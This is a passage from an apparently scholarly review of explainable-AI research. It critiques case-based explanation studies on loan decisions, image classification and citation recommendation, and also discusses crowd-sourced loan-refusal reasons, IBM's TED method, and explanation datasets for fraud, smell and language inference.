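- x₃ is debt payments as a share of monthly income, from 0 (under 25%) to 3 (over 75%).

That makes 64 combinations, of which they removed 10 as unrealistic. A formula decided the remaining 54 applications. For applicants with a job it was

f = 8(x₁ − 2)² + 3x₂³ − x₃⁴ + 4,

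and the lender accepted anyone with f of at least 32. (A second formula covered applicants without a job.) Someone employed for less than a year, with a credit score between 650 and 750 and debt payments between 25% and 50% of income, gets 8 + 24 − 1 + 4 = 35 and receives the loan. If the debt payments go up one band, the score drops to 20 and the lender refuses.

Amiri and colleagues trained neural networks on all 54 applications, then used LIME to rank the three features by importance for each decision. LIME ranked all three correctly about 18% of the time and got the second most important one right 32% of the time. Random ordering would give about 17% and 33%. Amiri and colleagues suggested that LIME did poorly because it tested altered applications with values that no real application could have, and that supplying the permitted values would help. Doing so would add content to the explanation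 method, but not outside knowledge, because anyone can read the permitted values off the training data.

For their own study, Weber and colleagues trained a network that classified all 54 applications correctly. They kept no applications aside for testing and thought the network had probably overfitted, meaning it had memorised its examples. They then wrote 15 explanation categories, using their own knowledge of credit assessment and material found online. One category was "despite no job, credit score is excellent then accept".

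These categories are much like the rules that MYCIN printed when a doctor typed WHY. They give the conditions under which the lender accepts or rejects, but not the reasons a lender should care about those conditions, which Clancey would have called support. An applicant could usefully learn from them which rule applied, but they contain nothing beyond the three features and the decision.

The supplemental features have the same limitation. Weber and colleagues created 29 by combining the values of some features with the decision, and described the five they found useful. One marks applicants the lender accepted despite debt payments above 75% of income, another marks rejected applicants with payments that high, and a third marks accepted applicants with a credit score below 650. A program can calculate all five from the application and the decision, so they add no facts about the case.

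The input and output also determine which explanation is right, because all 54 applications differ and each has one category, which the researchers defined by its features and decision. By the entropy test, no uncertainty remains even before anyone adds a feature. The baseline still fell short of 100% because it had on average fewer than four applications per category to learn from. It also could never get a category with only one application right in leave-one-out testing, because holding out that application left no example of the category.

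Weber and colleagues ran the study twice. In the first version, they replaced each application's three values with a label, such as "application 17", because designers sometimes have no access to the form in which a model received its inputs. When the program sets application 17 aside, no other application has the same label, so the label is useless. That leaves only the decision, and two possible decisions are not enough to tell 15 explanations apart. Any feature calculated from the three values then restores some of the information that the researchers had removed. The best feature, which marked accepted applicants with low credit scores, raised accuracy from 17.9% to 28.6%.

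The second version is more informative because the baseline included the three values. Adding all five features raised accuracy from 53.6% to 66.1%. Added individually, only one feature raised accuracy, to 58.9%. It marked rejected applicants who had a credit score below 750 and debt payments of at least 25% of income. Two others made no difference, and the last two reduced accuracy to 50% and 46.4%. Weber and colleagues suspected that some of the features were redundant once the program had the actual inputs.

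The reported percentages also don't fit a total of 54 applications, because every accuracy in the loan study is a multiple of 1/56. For example, 53.57% is 30 out of 56 and 66.07% is 37 out of 56. The program may have run on 56 cases, perhaps because two applications were in the file twice. A duplicate would matter a little, because the program could find the answer to one copy by looking at the other. It would not change the overall picture, but the numbers are small, with the two versions of the study gaining six and seven right answers.

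Weber and colleagues appear to have selected the features and measured the gain on the same cases, which inflates the result. Suppose all 29 features were worthless and adding any one changed ten of the 56 answers, with each change equally likely to fix or introduce a mistake. Adding one feature would gain nothing on average, but the result would typically vary by about three correct answers in either direction (√10 ≈ 3.2). If the results for different features varied independently, the best of the 29 would gain about six correct answers by chance.

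The real features probably had some value, since they resemble the categories they help to choose. But the same people wrote both, and someone who has just written a rule about low credit scores is likely to think of a feature that marks low credit scores. In a fairer test, one team would write the explanations and another would propose features, which would then be scored on applications that nobody had used to select them.

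The network's 100% on loan decisions and the 53.6% for explanations also don't show that explaining requires more than deciding. The network was scored on the applications it trained on, whereas leave-one-out testing scores the program on cases it has not stored. Besides, choosing among 15 answers is harder than choosing between two. To compare the tasks, the researchers would have to use the same method and test for both.

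### Dogs, trucks and a frog

For the image study, Weber and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The pictures are so blurred that people identify only about 90% of them correctly. The researchers used the dogs, trucks, cats and horses to train VGG-16, a well-known image network, to tell whether a picture showed a dog. It was right 85% of the time. If the four classes were equally common in the test, always answering "not dog" would have been right 75% of the time.

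The explanations were pairs of example pictures, although the method as Weber and colleagues describe it calls for explanations in words, even for images. They did not want to decide which pair was right for each picture, because they were also going to choose the features. They therefore left the decision to a calculation, as a stand-in for an expert:

1. They collected the dog pictures that the classifier had wrongly labelled "not dog".
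2. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from it. The list of numbers is the picture's embedding.
3. For each test picture, they found the two misclassified dogs with the most similar embeddings. Each pair found this way was a candidate explanation category.
4. They matched each test picture to the pair it resembled most, kept the 12 pairs that matched the most pictures, and drew 10 test pictures at random for each.

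If v is the embedding of a picture, and aₖ and bₖ are the embeddings of the two dogs in pair k, then the right explanation is the pair with the largest value of

½ [cos(v, aₖ) + cos(v, bₖ)],

where the cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and lower the further their directions diverge. (Weber and colleagues used the median of the two cosines, which for two numbers is the average.) This protected the study from the researchers' own preferences, but it also means that the picture completely determines the right explanation. No expert or textbook contributed anything to it.

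The baseline used only the picture's true class and the classifier's answer, not the picture itself. These allow at most eight combinations. A fixed rule that assigns one explanation to each combination can cover only eight of the 12 pairs, so it can be right for at most 80 of the 120 pictures. Almost any measurement of the picture could improve on that.

Weber and colleagues tried five such measurements. Saliency, which scores how strongly each part of a picture affects the classifier's output, came from the model being explained. "Truck similarity" was 1 for trucks, and for other pictures it was the cosine between the picture's embedding and a typical truck's. "Frog similarity" was the cosine with a typical frog's embedding. For the last two, they checked by eye whether a dog's eyes and nose formed a visible triangle and whether its two front paws were clearly distinguishable.

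Frog similarity was the most useful single feature, raising accuracy from 24.2% to 32.5%. Adding truck similarity gave the best result, 36.7%. Weber and colleagues considered the frog external to the model and its data, because frogs were not among the four classes they had selected, and classed it as common-sense knowledge.

But the frog may have helped for a reason unrelated to frogs. A picture's similarity to any fixed reference picture gives partial information about where its embedding lies, and that location determines the right pair of dogs. In the same way, knowing a house's distance from any landmark, such as a church, helps narrow down which post office is nearest to it. This explanation applies most directly if frog similarity was measured with the same autoencoder that defined the categories. Weber and colleagues mention no other source of embeddings, but they don't specify whether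 they used the autoencoder for the frog. Replacing the frog with a boat or random noise would show whether frogs mattered. If accuracy rose just as much, knowledge about frogs would have played no part.

The triangle and the paws are closer to outside knowledge in the hypothesis's sense, since a person had to know what a dog's face looks like to think of them, but they helped less. The triangle alone raised the number of right answers from 29 to 31. Adding the paws to the best combination reduced the number from 44 to 42, and adding the triangle instead reduced it to 41. However, a combination of both features with saliency and truck similarity reached 41 without the frog, so they may have had some value.

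These uneven results are hard to interpret. Truck similarity alone reduced the number of pictures right from 29 at baseline to 22, yet adding it to frog similarity gained five. The improvement of 15 pictures over the baseline is probably too large to be luck, but it mainly shows that measurements of a picture help predict a quantity calculated from that picture.

### Why a program recommended a citation

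The third study, *Investigating Textual Case-Based XAI* (2018), was the earliest. Weber, Johs and colleagues wanted to explain the output of Citeomatic, a neural network from the Allen Institute for AI that recommends citations for a given paper. They reasoned that if problems and solutions in a field are related in regular ways, some existing body of knowledge should describe how. For citations, this was citation analysis, the study of how documents relate to the works they cite.

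The researchers took two explanation categories from that field, "background" and "paraphrasing". They submitted ten scientific articles to the recommender and obtained 100 cases, as Weber and colleagues reported in 2021. The baseline again treated each input only as a label. Its accuracy of 63.4% rose to 70.3% with a feature called W2V, to 71.5% with one called "size", and to 72.6% with both. W2V refers to word2vec, a method that represents words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers.

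Of the three studies, this one gives the strongest evidence of using outside knowledge. The researchers did not invent its categories to suit their data, and people helped to label the citations. Word2vec also learns from large amounts of text, so a measure that uses it can draw on facts about language that the two documents don't contain. But Citeomatic already turns the text of papers into its own embeddings. Since the baseline removed the text, the gain could again come mostly from restoring what the explained model had. Separating the two possibilities would require comparing a feature from word2vec with one from Citeomatic's embeddings.

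The baseline is also hard to judge without the proportions of the two categories. If 63 of the 100 citations were background, a program that always answered "background" would do about as well. The 100 cases came from only ten articles, so when the program sets aside one recommendation for an article, it may still have the other nine in memory and could infer from them that the article mostly received background recommendations. Leaving out a whole article at a time would test whether the method works for a new one. Leave-one-out testing on 100 cases should give whole percentages, so figures such as 63.43% must be averages of several runs or come from another procedure.

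### Knowing what to calculate

A defender of the hypothesis could accept most of this and still argue, with good reason, that the supplemental features bring in outside knowledge, even though their values follow from the input. A computer can calculate endlessly many things from a loan application, and nearly all of them are useless for explaining the decision. Someone has to know, for example, that a lender may make an exception for an applicant with excellent credit. This argument would support the weaker form of the hypothesis.

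An example in *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) illustrates the reply. A machine has to predict which of two symbols belongs at each point on a plane, and the pattern looks random. Then a geographer tells it what else is at those locations, and it works out that one symbol marks port cities. Its accuracy rises from chance to 100%. The positions had always determined the answer, but the machine couldn't have worked out how from the points it had. The paper concedes that a neural network might in principle reconstruct such knowledge from enough data, but says the difficulty in practice is having enough.

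People need this kind of knowledge even when a model is simple enough to read. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) concerns models that are transparent by design, such as decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions. People often wrongly assume that the first question in a tree is about the most important feature. Getting a useful explanation out of a transparent model can take technical skill, expertise in the field and background knowledge, none of which the model contains.

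The reply is sound in general, but the loan study is a poor example of it. The geographer supplied a map, which contains facts that the coordinates don't, whereas the loan features required hardly any facts about lending. Four of the five have the same form: one of three features is above or below a cut-off, and the lender made a certain decision. Each of the three has four ordered values and therefore three possible cut-offs, so with two directions and two decisions there are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 possible features of this form. A program could list all 36 without knowing what a loan is, then keep the ones that raised accuracy, as the researchers did to narrow their 29 down to five.

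This suggests a simple control, which is to compare the automatic list with the features that people thought of. If the list worked as well, the study would not be evidence that lending knowledge helped. If the researchers' features worked better on applications they had not used for selection, the weaker form of the hypothesis would gain some support. Weber and colleagues came close to this point when they noted that their loan features were functions based on rules and connected them with explanation-based learning, an older approach in which a program uses a theory of its field to generalise from a single example.

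The port example is also limited because the geographer's knowledge improved a prediction. It shows that outside knowledge can help a learner with too little data, whatever the task. The hypothesis is about a difference between training a model and explaining it, so supporting it requires a case where a model predicts well without knowledge that people need to explain its predictions. The tetracycline rule was such a case, because age was enough to make the decision but not to explain it.

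### Explanations that nobody received

No loan applicant, researcher or other user saw any of the explanations in these studies. Accuracy measured agreement with categories that the researchers or their calculation had assigned, so a program could score 100% and still give explanations that nobody found useful.

This problem affects the image study most. A person who asks why the classifier answered "not dog" would be shown two dogs that it had wrongly labelled "not dog". If the new picture shows a dog, the viewer might gather that the classifier has trouble with dogs of this sort, but if it shows a truck, it's hard to see what the viewer would learn. The two dogs also had no part in producing the answer, because they came from the test pictures, which the classifier had not trained on, and were not used to classify the new picture.

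In *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, Dodge (2022) argues against explaining by example in general. One experiment he cites compared four styles of written explanation for automated decisions. Participants judged explanations that described a similar past case less appropriate and less fair than some of the others, mostly when they saw several styles side by side. Dodge and his colleagues found the same with a model trained on real data about reoffending. For 16% of the test cases, the explanation contradicted the prediction, because fewer than half of the people with identical records had the predicted outcome.

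The evidence is mixed. Weber and colleagues cite user studies in which examples worked well, and Dodge quotes a survey of 1,102 papers on explanation by example that found fewer than five with adequate user tests. With so few tests, it is too early to conclude that people dislike examples in every setting.

Dodge distinguishes explanation by example from case-based reasoning, and his objection applies to only part of this work. In the loan and citation studies, the user would read a rule or a reason but never see the earlier applicant or article the program had copied it from. In another experiment he cites, explanations in the form of rules slightly improved people's understanding of a system, but both rules and examples persuaded people to follow its advice even when the advice was wrong, and neither improved their performance on the task. This is a problem for the loan and citation studies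 too. The loan categories are rules, so choosing the right one more often would not guarantee better decisions by the people who read it.

Dodge's second argument bears more directly on the hypothesis. Two cases that are close on the recorded features may be far apart on unrecorded ones. His example is a driver whose insurer compares her with a previous customer of similar age and driving history, without knowing how willing either is to take risks. Distance becomes less meaningful as more of the relevant facts are missing. Adding a case fact would change who counts as similar, which is what supplemental features are supposed to do. The loan study could not show this because its five features only rearranged the existing three.

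### Caveats, costs and follow-up

Weber and colleagues said their studies aimed to find out what difficulties the method might face. They acknowledged that none of the studies was a complete real-world scenario, and they called the gains in accuracy modest. In their view, finding features that raised accuracy showed that the hypothesis "has potential". They concluded that future work should use the explained model's own representation of its inputs instead of bare labels, and should include evaluation with people.

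They expected the effort of acquiring knowledge to be a problem, as it had been for expert systems. They argued that explanations tend to repeat, so a short list of categories can cover many decisions. The loan study is not very encouraging, since it needed 15 categories for 54 applications. By comparison, Clancey's single script of infection had covered 40 rules.

Supplemental features can also add work. Designers write a category once, but they need the value of each feature for every decision they want to explain. This is trivial if a program can calculate the value from the application. If a person has to look at each photograph for a triangle of eyes and nose, or ask each applicant whether an insurer is about to pay a bill, the work grows with the number of decisions. The features that are easiest to obtain are therefore often the ones that add no new facts. Pradeep and colleagues similarly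 observe that case-based systems in general can hold knowledge in their vocabulary, similarity measure, rules for adapting solutions and stored cases, but that developers seldom build up all four because of the expense.

The same group designed a system that draws on much richer outside sources. *Explanation Container in Case-Based Biomedical Question-Answering* (Goel, Johs and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that answers biomedical questions by consulting several databases, then ranks and explains the results. The agent keeps a separate collection of cases for explanation. Each pairs a problem (a result and its source database) with a solution (a way to explain the result, such as a rule or a language model trained on biomedical text).

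In their example, a researcher looks for existing drugs that might treat Kennedy disease, a rare muscle-wasting disorder. The agent first finds the one gene responsible, which encodes a receptor for male sex hormones. It then finds 194 drugs that act on that receptor and identifies one of them, hydroxyflutamide, as a blocker. Goel and colleagues add that low testosterone protects women who carry the mutation, which makes blocking the receptor a plausible treatment. They warn that long-term use of a hormone blocker would need careful thought.

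This is the kind of general knowledge that the loan study lacked. But the agent looks up its answers in databases. There is no trained model that reached the same answers from narrower data, so the example cannot show that explaining took broader knowledge than training. Goel and colleagues planned to test the explanations with users but had not yet done so.

Other researchers have used case-based reasoning to choose a method of explanation, which is a different task. Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon (2024), in *A Practical Exploration of the Convergence of Case-Based Reasoning*, describe iSee, a platform that uses past experience to match explanation techniques to particular systems and users. Its library holds more than 70 techniques, including LIME-style attribution. iSee may help a bank decide whether to give an applicant a list of important features or a similar past case, but most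 such techniques still take their content from the model and its data. Pradeep and colleagues summarise the method of Weber, Shrestha and Johs but do not retest it.

Weber and colleagues, in their 2024 critique of the field, attributed inconsistent evaluation partly to insufficient scientific rigour and partly to the difficulty of working across disciplines. Their own three studies would benefit from being repeated more strictly. Amiri and colleagues published the 54 loan applications, so anyone could rerun the loan experiment with the 36 automatic features and with separate cases for selection and scoring. Nobody appears to have done this or replicated the image and citation studies.

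## Reasons for refusing a loan: what people ask for and what a model can learn to give

In the study of 54 loan decisions, the researchers wrote the list of possible explanations themselves, and an applicant might have wanted different ones. Chander and Srinivasan (2019), in *Creation of User Friendly Datasets*, asked members of the public instead. They concluded that lending data seldom contain the facts people accept as reasons, which favours the hypothesis. In the same year, a team at IBM trained models that picked the right explanation more than 96% of the time, using the same inputs they used for the decision, which seems to count against the hypothesis. Both results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the public was explaining an imaginary refusal and the IBM team had produced its explanations by applying rules to the inputs.

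### Sixty reasons for an imaginary refusal

Chander and Srinivasan, of Fujitsu Laboratories of America, recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers read about someone who applied to a bank for a $12,000 car loan, was turned down by the bank's AI system, and wants to know why. Each worker could write up to ten explanations. The researchers ran four versions of the survey, because in the first two the workers mostly repeated whatever the question had mentioned.

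| Survey | Workers | What the workers knew | Their explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Details about the applicant, such as an income of $28,000 | Mostly about those details |
| 2 | 50 | Five kinds of feature the AI might use, such as credit history | Only about those features |
| 3 | 50 | Nothing about the applicant or the features | Diverse |
| 4 | 200 | The same as in survey 3, with a request for both good and poor explanations | Diverse |

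The resulting dataset, Xnet, has 2,432 responses. Linguists corrected the wording and sorted the responses into 16 broad categories, such as "job". Each category had two to seven subcategories, such as "no job" and "unstable job", for a total of 60 distinct reasons. Credit, job, income and debt came up most often, according to *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (Srinivasan, Chander and Pezeshkpour, 2019). A few workers mentioned failed background checks or incomplete applications.

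Chander and Srinivasan found that lending datasets seldom have the features people accept as reasons. A model may instead learn from an "external risk estimate" or "trades with high utilization ratio", which mean little to most applicants. Srinivasan and colleagues built a generative adversarial network to write explanations for applicants. In this kind of system, one neural network learns to produce sentences that another cannot tell from real ones. Given a reason such as "no job", it wrote a suitable sentence. But the researchers did not connect it to a loan model, because people's reasons so rarely matched the features such models use. Someone still had to choose the reason, which is the step the hypothesis predicts will be difficult.

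Part of the gap is only vocabulary. The unfamiliar features come from a dataset of about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit, which the credit-scoring company FICO released in 2018. Another of its features, "net fraction revolving burden", is the applicant's credit-card and similar debt as a percentage of the credit limit. Turning a high value into "you owe too much on your cards" requires no new facts. But the dataset comes from credit reports and contains nothing that would support a reason about employment, such as "your job is too recent".

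Other lending data do have some of the features people accept. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used public US mortgage records that list each applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio, and the 54 invented applications included job stability. Chander and Srinivasan do not report how many datasets they checked, so it is hard to know how general the gap is.

The more serious objection is that there was no model and no refusal. The workers gave diverse reasons only when they had no information about the applicant, so the diversity may reflect their uncertainty more than what an applicant would want to know. A real applicant knows their own income and debts, so they are more like the workers in the first survey, who talked mostly about those two things. The 60 reasons cover why banks might refuse people in general, and a single applicant may need only one or two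 of them.

The workers' reasons may also differ from the model's. Suppose a bank's model has no information about employment. Telling an applicant that their job is too unstable might satisfy them, but it would not be the real reason for the refusal. A faithful explanation would have to leave jobs out, so the missing job data is no obstacle to giving one. US lenders also can't simply choose the reasons applicants find satisfying because, as Agarwal and colleagues note, a federal rule called Regulation B requires them to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal.

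The editing of Xnet makes this problem worse. Chander and Srinivasan discarded responses they considered badly formed, such as the applicant being poor, or biased, such as the applicant being a woman. This is sensible if the aim is to collect acceptable reasons, but if a model did treat women worse, the discarded response about the applicant being a woman would be the faithful explanation.

Even so, the workers' guesses were realistic. US mortgage lenders report their reasons for refusals using nine standard codes:

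- debt-to-income ratio
- employment history
- credit history
- collateral
- insufficient cash
- unverifiable information
- incomplete application
- mortgage insurance denied
- other

The four most common topics in Xnet all have a counterpart on this list. Xnet is therefore reasonable evidence about what vocabulary is needed to explain loan refusals, but not about which facts a particular explanation would be missing.

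### Questions about the system behind the decision

People who can ask their own questions want to know about more than the decision. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little knowledge of AI, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retirees and care workers. Each participant had to vote on whether to adopt one of two systems: an algorithm that the Austrian employment agency had commissioned to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work, or a wristband that detects when an elderly person falls.

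Participants had 30 minutes to ask a researcher anything they liked. Halfway through, they received a shortened version of the XAI Question Bank, a widely cited list of questions that users might ask about an AI system. Schmude and colleagues counted 187 questions about how the systems worked, 89 about using them, 69 about their context and 43 about data. Questions about context covered why anyone wanted the system, who was responsible for it and what would happen after its introduction. Use and context made up about 41% of the questions. That share would probably have been higher without the Question Bank, since many of the technical questions came up only after participants had seen it.

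An explanation needs less outside knowledge than these numbers suggest. Thirty-one of the questions were about operating the device, and a manual would answer them. Nearly all of these were about the wristband, such as whether people could shower with it. Questions about the agency's intentions do need content that no training set contains, but the answer is the same for every job-seeker, so somebody can write it once. That answer doesn't help to choose between explanations for two different people. None of the participants had received a decision from the system they discussed, so the study can't show what people ask after a refusal.

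In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023), Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues asked 12 art historians to think aloud while doing their own work with imgs.ai, a program that finds visually similar pictures in museum collections. The historians raised 11 kinds of question that were missing from the Question Bank, which was built with help from designers at IBM rather than end users. Some were about buttons and settings, and others were about who had made the program or which museum a painting came from.

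The museum question is a small but clear example of what the hypothesis describes. Software can match pictures by appearance without knowing who owns them, but a historian wants to know who does. Whether the answer counts as an explanation depends on one's view of explanation. On the narrow view it doesn't, because ownership played no part in the match.

People in different cultures may also prefer different kinds of explanation. Carman and Peters (2024), in *Understanding AI outputs*, distinguish internalist explanations, which refer to beliefs and desires, from externalist ones, which refer to rules and circumstances. For example, we can explain why a driver stopped at a red light by saying that she didn't want to break the law (internalist) or that the law requires drivers to stop (externalist). Psychological studies suggest that people in individualist societies, mostly Western ones,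 prefer internalist explanations, and that people in collectivist societies do not clearly share this preference.

An internalist explanation for refusing a loan might be that the system rated the applicant's debt as too high. An externalist explanation might be that the bank limits debt to 40% of income and the applicant's is 45%. The externalist explanation includes a rule that the training data may not state, so satisfying both kinds of reader takes more content than satisfying one. It takes only a little more, because the same statement of the rule applies to every applicant who exceeds the limit.

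This is speculative, because the psychological studies examined how people explain human behaviour. Research on explainable AI has done little to settle it. Carman and Peters reviewed over 200 user studies from 2012 to 2022 and found no sign in 93.7% of them that the researchers were aware culture might matter. Almost half did not report participants' cultural background, and 81.3% of those that did had sampled only Western populations. Chander and Srinivasan do not report where their workers came from either.

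### Teaching a model the reasons along with the decisions

Whichever reasons people want, a system has to select the right one for each case. Weber, Shrestha and Johs expected this to require supplemental features. In *TED*, Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019) tried to do it without such features. Their method, Teaching Explanations for Decisions, imitates a supervisor who trains a new loan officer by going through past applications and giving the decision and the reason for each.

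An ordinary classifier learns from pairs of input and decision (X, Y), whereas TED learns from triples (X, Y, E) that include the explanation. In its simplest version, it has three steps:

1. Merge each decision with its explanation into a single label.
2. Train any standard classifier to predict the merged labels from X.
3. Split each predicted label back into a decision and an explanation.

Suppose a lender approves applications for one reason, "meets all criteria", and refuses them for either "insufficient salary" or "too much existing debt". Combining each decision with its reason gives three labels. If the classifier predicts "refuse + too much existing debt" for a new application, the applicant receives both the decision and the reason. The reason does not have to mention any input feature. For example, "loan information is not trustworthy" could stand for a pattern that an experienced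 officer recognises across many features.

TED therefore trains a new model to do both jobs, whereas most of the methods described so far explain an existing one. Hind and colleagues aim to reproduce the reasoning of a human expert. TED does not report how the model reached its decision, and they do not claim that it does. The model learns its justifications from examples, and they may or may not be faithful. It might arrive at "too much existing debt" through another feature that is correlated with debt, and nothing in the training would prevent this.

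Hind and colleagues tested TED on two tasks:

| Task | Decision accuracy without explanations in training | Decision accuracy with them | Explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 96.5% | 97.4% | 96.3% |
| Home-equity loans | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

For tic-tac-toe, the researchers took all 4,520 legal positions in which the game was not over. They used simple rules to give each position a preferred move and a reason for it: to win, to block the opponent, to threaten a win, or to fill an empty square. They then trained a small neural network to predict both the move and the reason. They held back a tenth of the positions for testing, so the improvement in choosing moves amounts to about four positions out of 452. It is safer to conclude that learning the reasons did no harm than that it helped.

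The loan task used the FICO dataset, which has no explanations, so the researchers created some by having an algorithm learn two rules that describe reliable borrowers. One requires at least 23 accounts in good standing, an external risk estimate of at least 70 and revolving debt of at most 63% of the credit limit. The other sets different thresholds for people with fewer accounts. Applicants who satisfied a rule received that rule as their explanation, and the rest received the conditions they had failed. This made eight explanations in total.

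*Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (Hind, Wei and Zhang, 2020) made the task harder in several ways and added a dataset of 9,999 employees, in which the model had to predict who was likely to leave a company and why. When the number of possible explanations rose from nine to more than 30, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, stayed close to 100% accurate. Two other common algorithms, LightGBM and the support vector machine, became unstable, and in some settings their explanations were right only half the time. The accuracy of LightGBM's decisions also sometimes fell, by as much as 40 percentage points, so adding explanations is harmless only with a suitable algorithm.

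They then removed 90% of the explanations from the training data, trained a first model on the remaining 10%, used it to fill in the missing explanations, and trained TED on the completed set. Accuracy fell only slightly, except with the support vector machine. It fell moderately when only 1% of the explanations remained. An expert might therefore need to explain only a few hundred decisions out of thousands.

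The last test simulated disagreement between people. Two loan officers may draw the line between medium and high debt in different places. If the official line is at t and an applicant's debt is x, the researchers set the probability that an officer puts the applicant below the line at

1 / (1 + e^((x − t)/s)),

where s controls how wide the grey area is. With the line at 60% of the credit limit and s equal to 10 points, an applicant at 65% has a 38% chance of falling below the line, while one at 90% has only a 5% chance. As the grey area widened, accuracy fell gradually. Random forest and LightGBM stayed close to the score of an "oracle" that already knew the original rules.

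### Why the inputs had to be enough

These results seem to show that choosing an explanation takes nothing beyond the original inputs. But the researchers had calculated every explanation from those inputs, so before any training took place

H(E | X) = 0.

The researchers built tasks in which no fact was missing, so the experiments could not have revealed a missing one. The experiments do show that standard algorithms can recover short rules from thousands of examples. Hind and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their accuracies might be artificially high for this reason.

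The decisions in the loan task were artificial as well. The two rules were only 72% accurate at predicting whether people had repaid. TED needs explanations that agree with the decisions, so the researchers changed the repayment records of the roughly 28% of applicants who did not fit the rules. The model's 99.6% therefore measures how well it reproduced the rules.

Explaining the changed records would probably have needed the most outside knowledge. Someone with an excellent credit report may default because of an illness or a lost job that no application could have mentioned. Hind and colleagues (2020) concede that explaining why a person defaulted, given only the application, "is not a trivial matter". They recommend TED when the same person makes the decision and explains it at the same time.

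The test with simulated disagreement gives a better idea of how TED would perform when facts are missing, because missing facts also make the explanations of identical records inconsistent. Even the oracle made mistakes when the explanations were inconsistent. In the earlier hospital bill example, a TED classifier would have the same 50% ceiling as any other rule without data on the insurer's payment.

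TED does establish that outside knowledge can enter a system through labels alone. An experienced manager on the research team wrote rules for the employee dataset, and an algorithm helped refine those rules. One of the resulting explanations was "promotion lag", meaning that an employee feels their last promotion was too long ago. The threshold varied by part of the company. The records already contained the number of months since each promotion, but not the concept of promotion lag. The rules supplied that concept through the explanation labels, without requiring a new feature.

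This fits the weaker form of the hypothesis, since training a model to decide takes pairs and training it to explain takes triples. It also suggests that supplemental features often substitute for examples. The program in the 54-case loan study had fewer than four applications per explanation to learn from, so a ready-made calculation could help it. TED had hundreds or thousands per explanation and could learn the calculation itself.

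But labels contain only an expert's conclusions. A TED model can output "promotion lag" without any information about why waiting for a promotion makes people leave. A user who asked why would get no further answer, like the doctor who typed WHY until MYCIN had no more rules to show. TED also can't give an explanation that is missing from its training labels, so an unusual applicant will receive the nearest standard reason.

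### Explanations that came from people

A fairer test of whether the inputs are enough would use explanations that people produced without following a rule. *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2019) came closer to such a test with data on smells and skin lesions, and its results were much worse than those for loans.

For skin lesions, models had to choose which of three diagnoses fit a photograph. Someone without medical expertise had sorted the pictures for each diagnosis into groups, 47 in all, and the researchers treated these groups as explanations. Models placed at most 45% of the test pictures in the right group, far better than guessing but far below 99%. They had 1,600 training pictures, about 34 per group, and one person's sense of which lesions look alike is harder to learn than a rule with three conditions.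 The shortfall is probably not due to a missing fact, since the person sorted the pictures by looking at them.

The smell data are more suggestive. They cover 476 molecules, with nearly 5,000 chemical features and average ratings from 49 people for each. The decision was which of three levels of pleasantness to assign a molecule's smell, and 19 other ratings, such as "musky" and "burnt", served as the explanation. Standard models using only the chemical features chose the right level for about half of the 69 test molecules, and the best of the new methods did so for 65%. Standard models using the 19 human ratings instead were right for 83%.

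The ratings thus carried information about pleasantness that the models did not get from the chemistry. The models may have missed it there because they had only 338 molecules to learn from. The same people also gave both kinds of rating, and someone who dislikes a smell may be quicker to call it burnt.

A study of payment fraud shows how misleading rule-based explanations can be. In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) trained a network called JOEL to detect fraud and explain each case with concepts such as "suspicious delivery". They labeled 9.3 million transactions by translating the rules of an older fraud detection system into these concepts. Three fraud experts then labeled 1,561 transactions by hand.

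The researchers scored each concept by the probability that JOEL ranks a transaction with the concept above one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. JOEL averaged 0.84 against labels made by the rules but only 0.54 against the experts' labels. Further training on some of the experts' labels raised the latter average to 0.61. Some concepts improved greatly, with "suspicious items" rising from 0.29 to 0.71, but others became worse.

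The fall from 0.84 to 0.54 could have happened because the experts had reasons that were not in the data, because the rules were a poor guide to the experts' thinking, or because the experts were inconsistent. Inconsistency is plausible, since the three experts reached accuracies of only 60% to 64% in a preliminary test. The researchers also suggested that the experts might have understood the concepts differently. To find out how much of the gap came from disagreement, they would have needed several experts to label the same transactions.

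Recent research on natural language inference makes that comparison possible. In this task, people read a text, judge whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither, and write a sentence explaining their choice. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts these explanations into eight categories, because people who agree on the answer often have different reasons. Six rely on the text, for example on the meaning of a word or on something the text does not mention. The other two rely on knowledge of the world.

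*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied these categories to two collections in which several people had explained their answers to the same texts. Agreement was measured on a scale where 1 means everyone gave the same kind of reason. When all four people had chosen the same answer, average agreement was 0.76 in one collection and 0.62 in the other. People with the same input and output therefore sometimes gave different kinds of reasons, which is direct evidence that H(E | X, Y) can be above zero when people write the explanations.

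Much of the variation in people's explanations came from personal habit. Everybody had read the same text, so the variation is not evidence of a missing fact. In the smaller collection, one person drew on inferences from world knowledge in 54% of their explanations, compared with 20% and 16% for two others. Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026), in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, therefore gave their models information about who was explaining, including a learned code for each person. The models' explanations were still only moderately similar in meaning to what that person had written, scoring 51 to 53 on a scale with a maximum of 100. Both versions of the system had this information, so comparing them does not show how much it helped.

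Explanations that rely on world knowledge contain information that the text lacks. For example, a person who judges that a man in a swimming pool is wet has used a fact about water. A classifier may give the right answer without representing that fact in a form anyone could read, so these explanations support the weaker form of the hypothesis.

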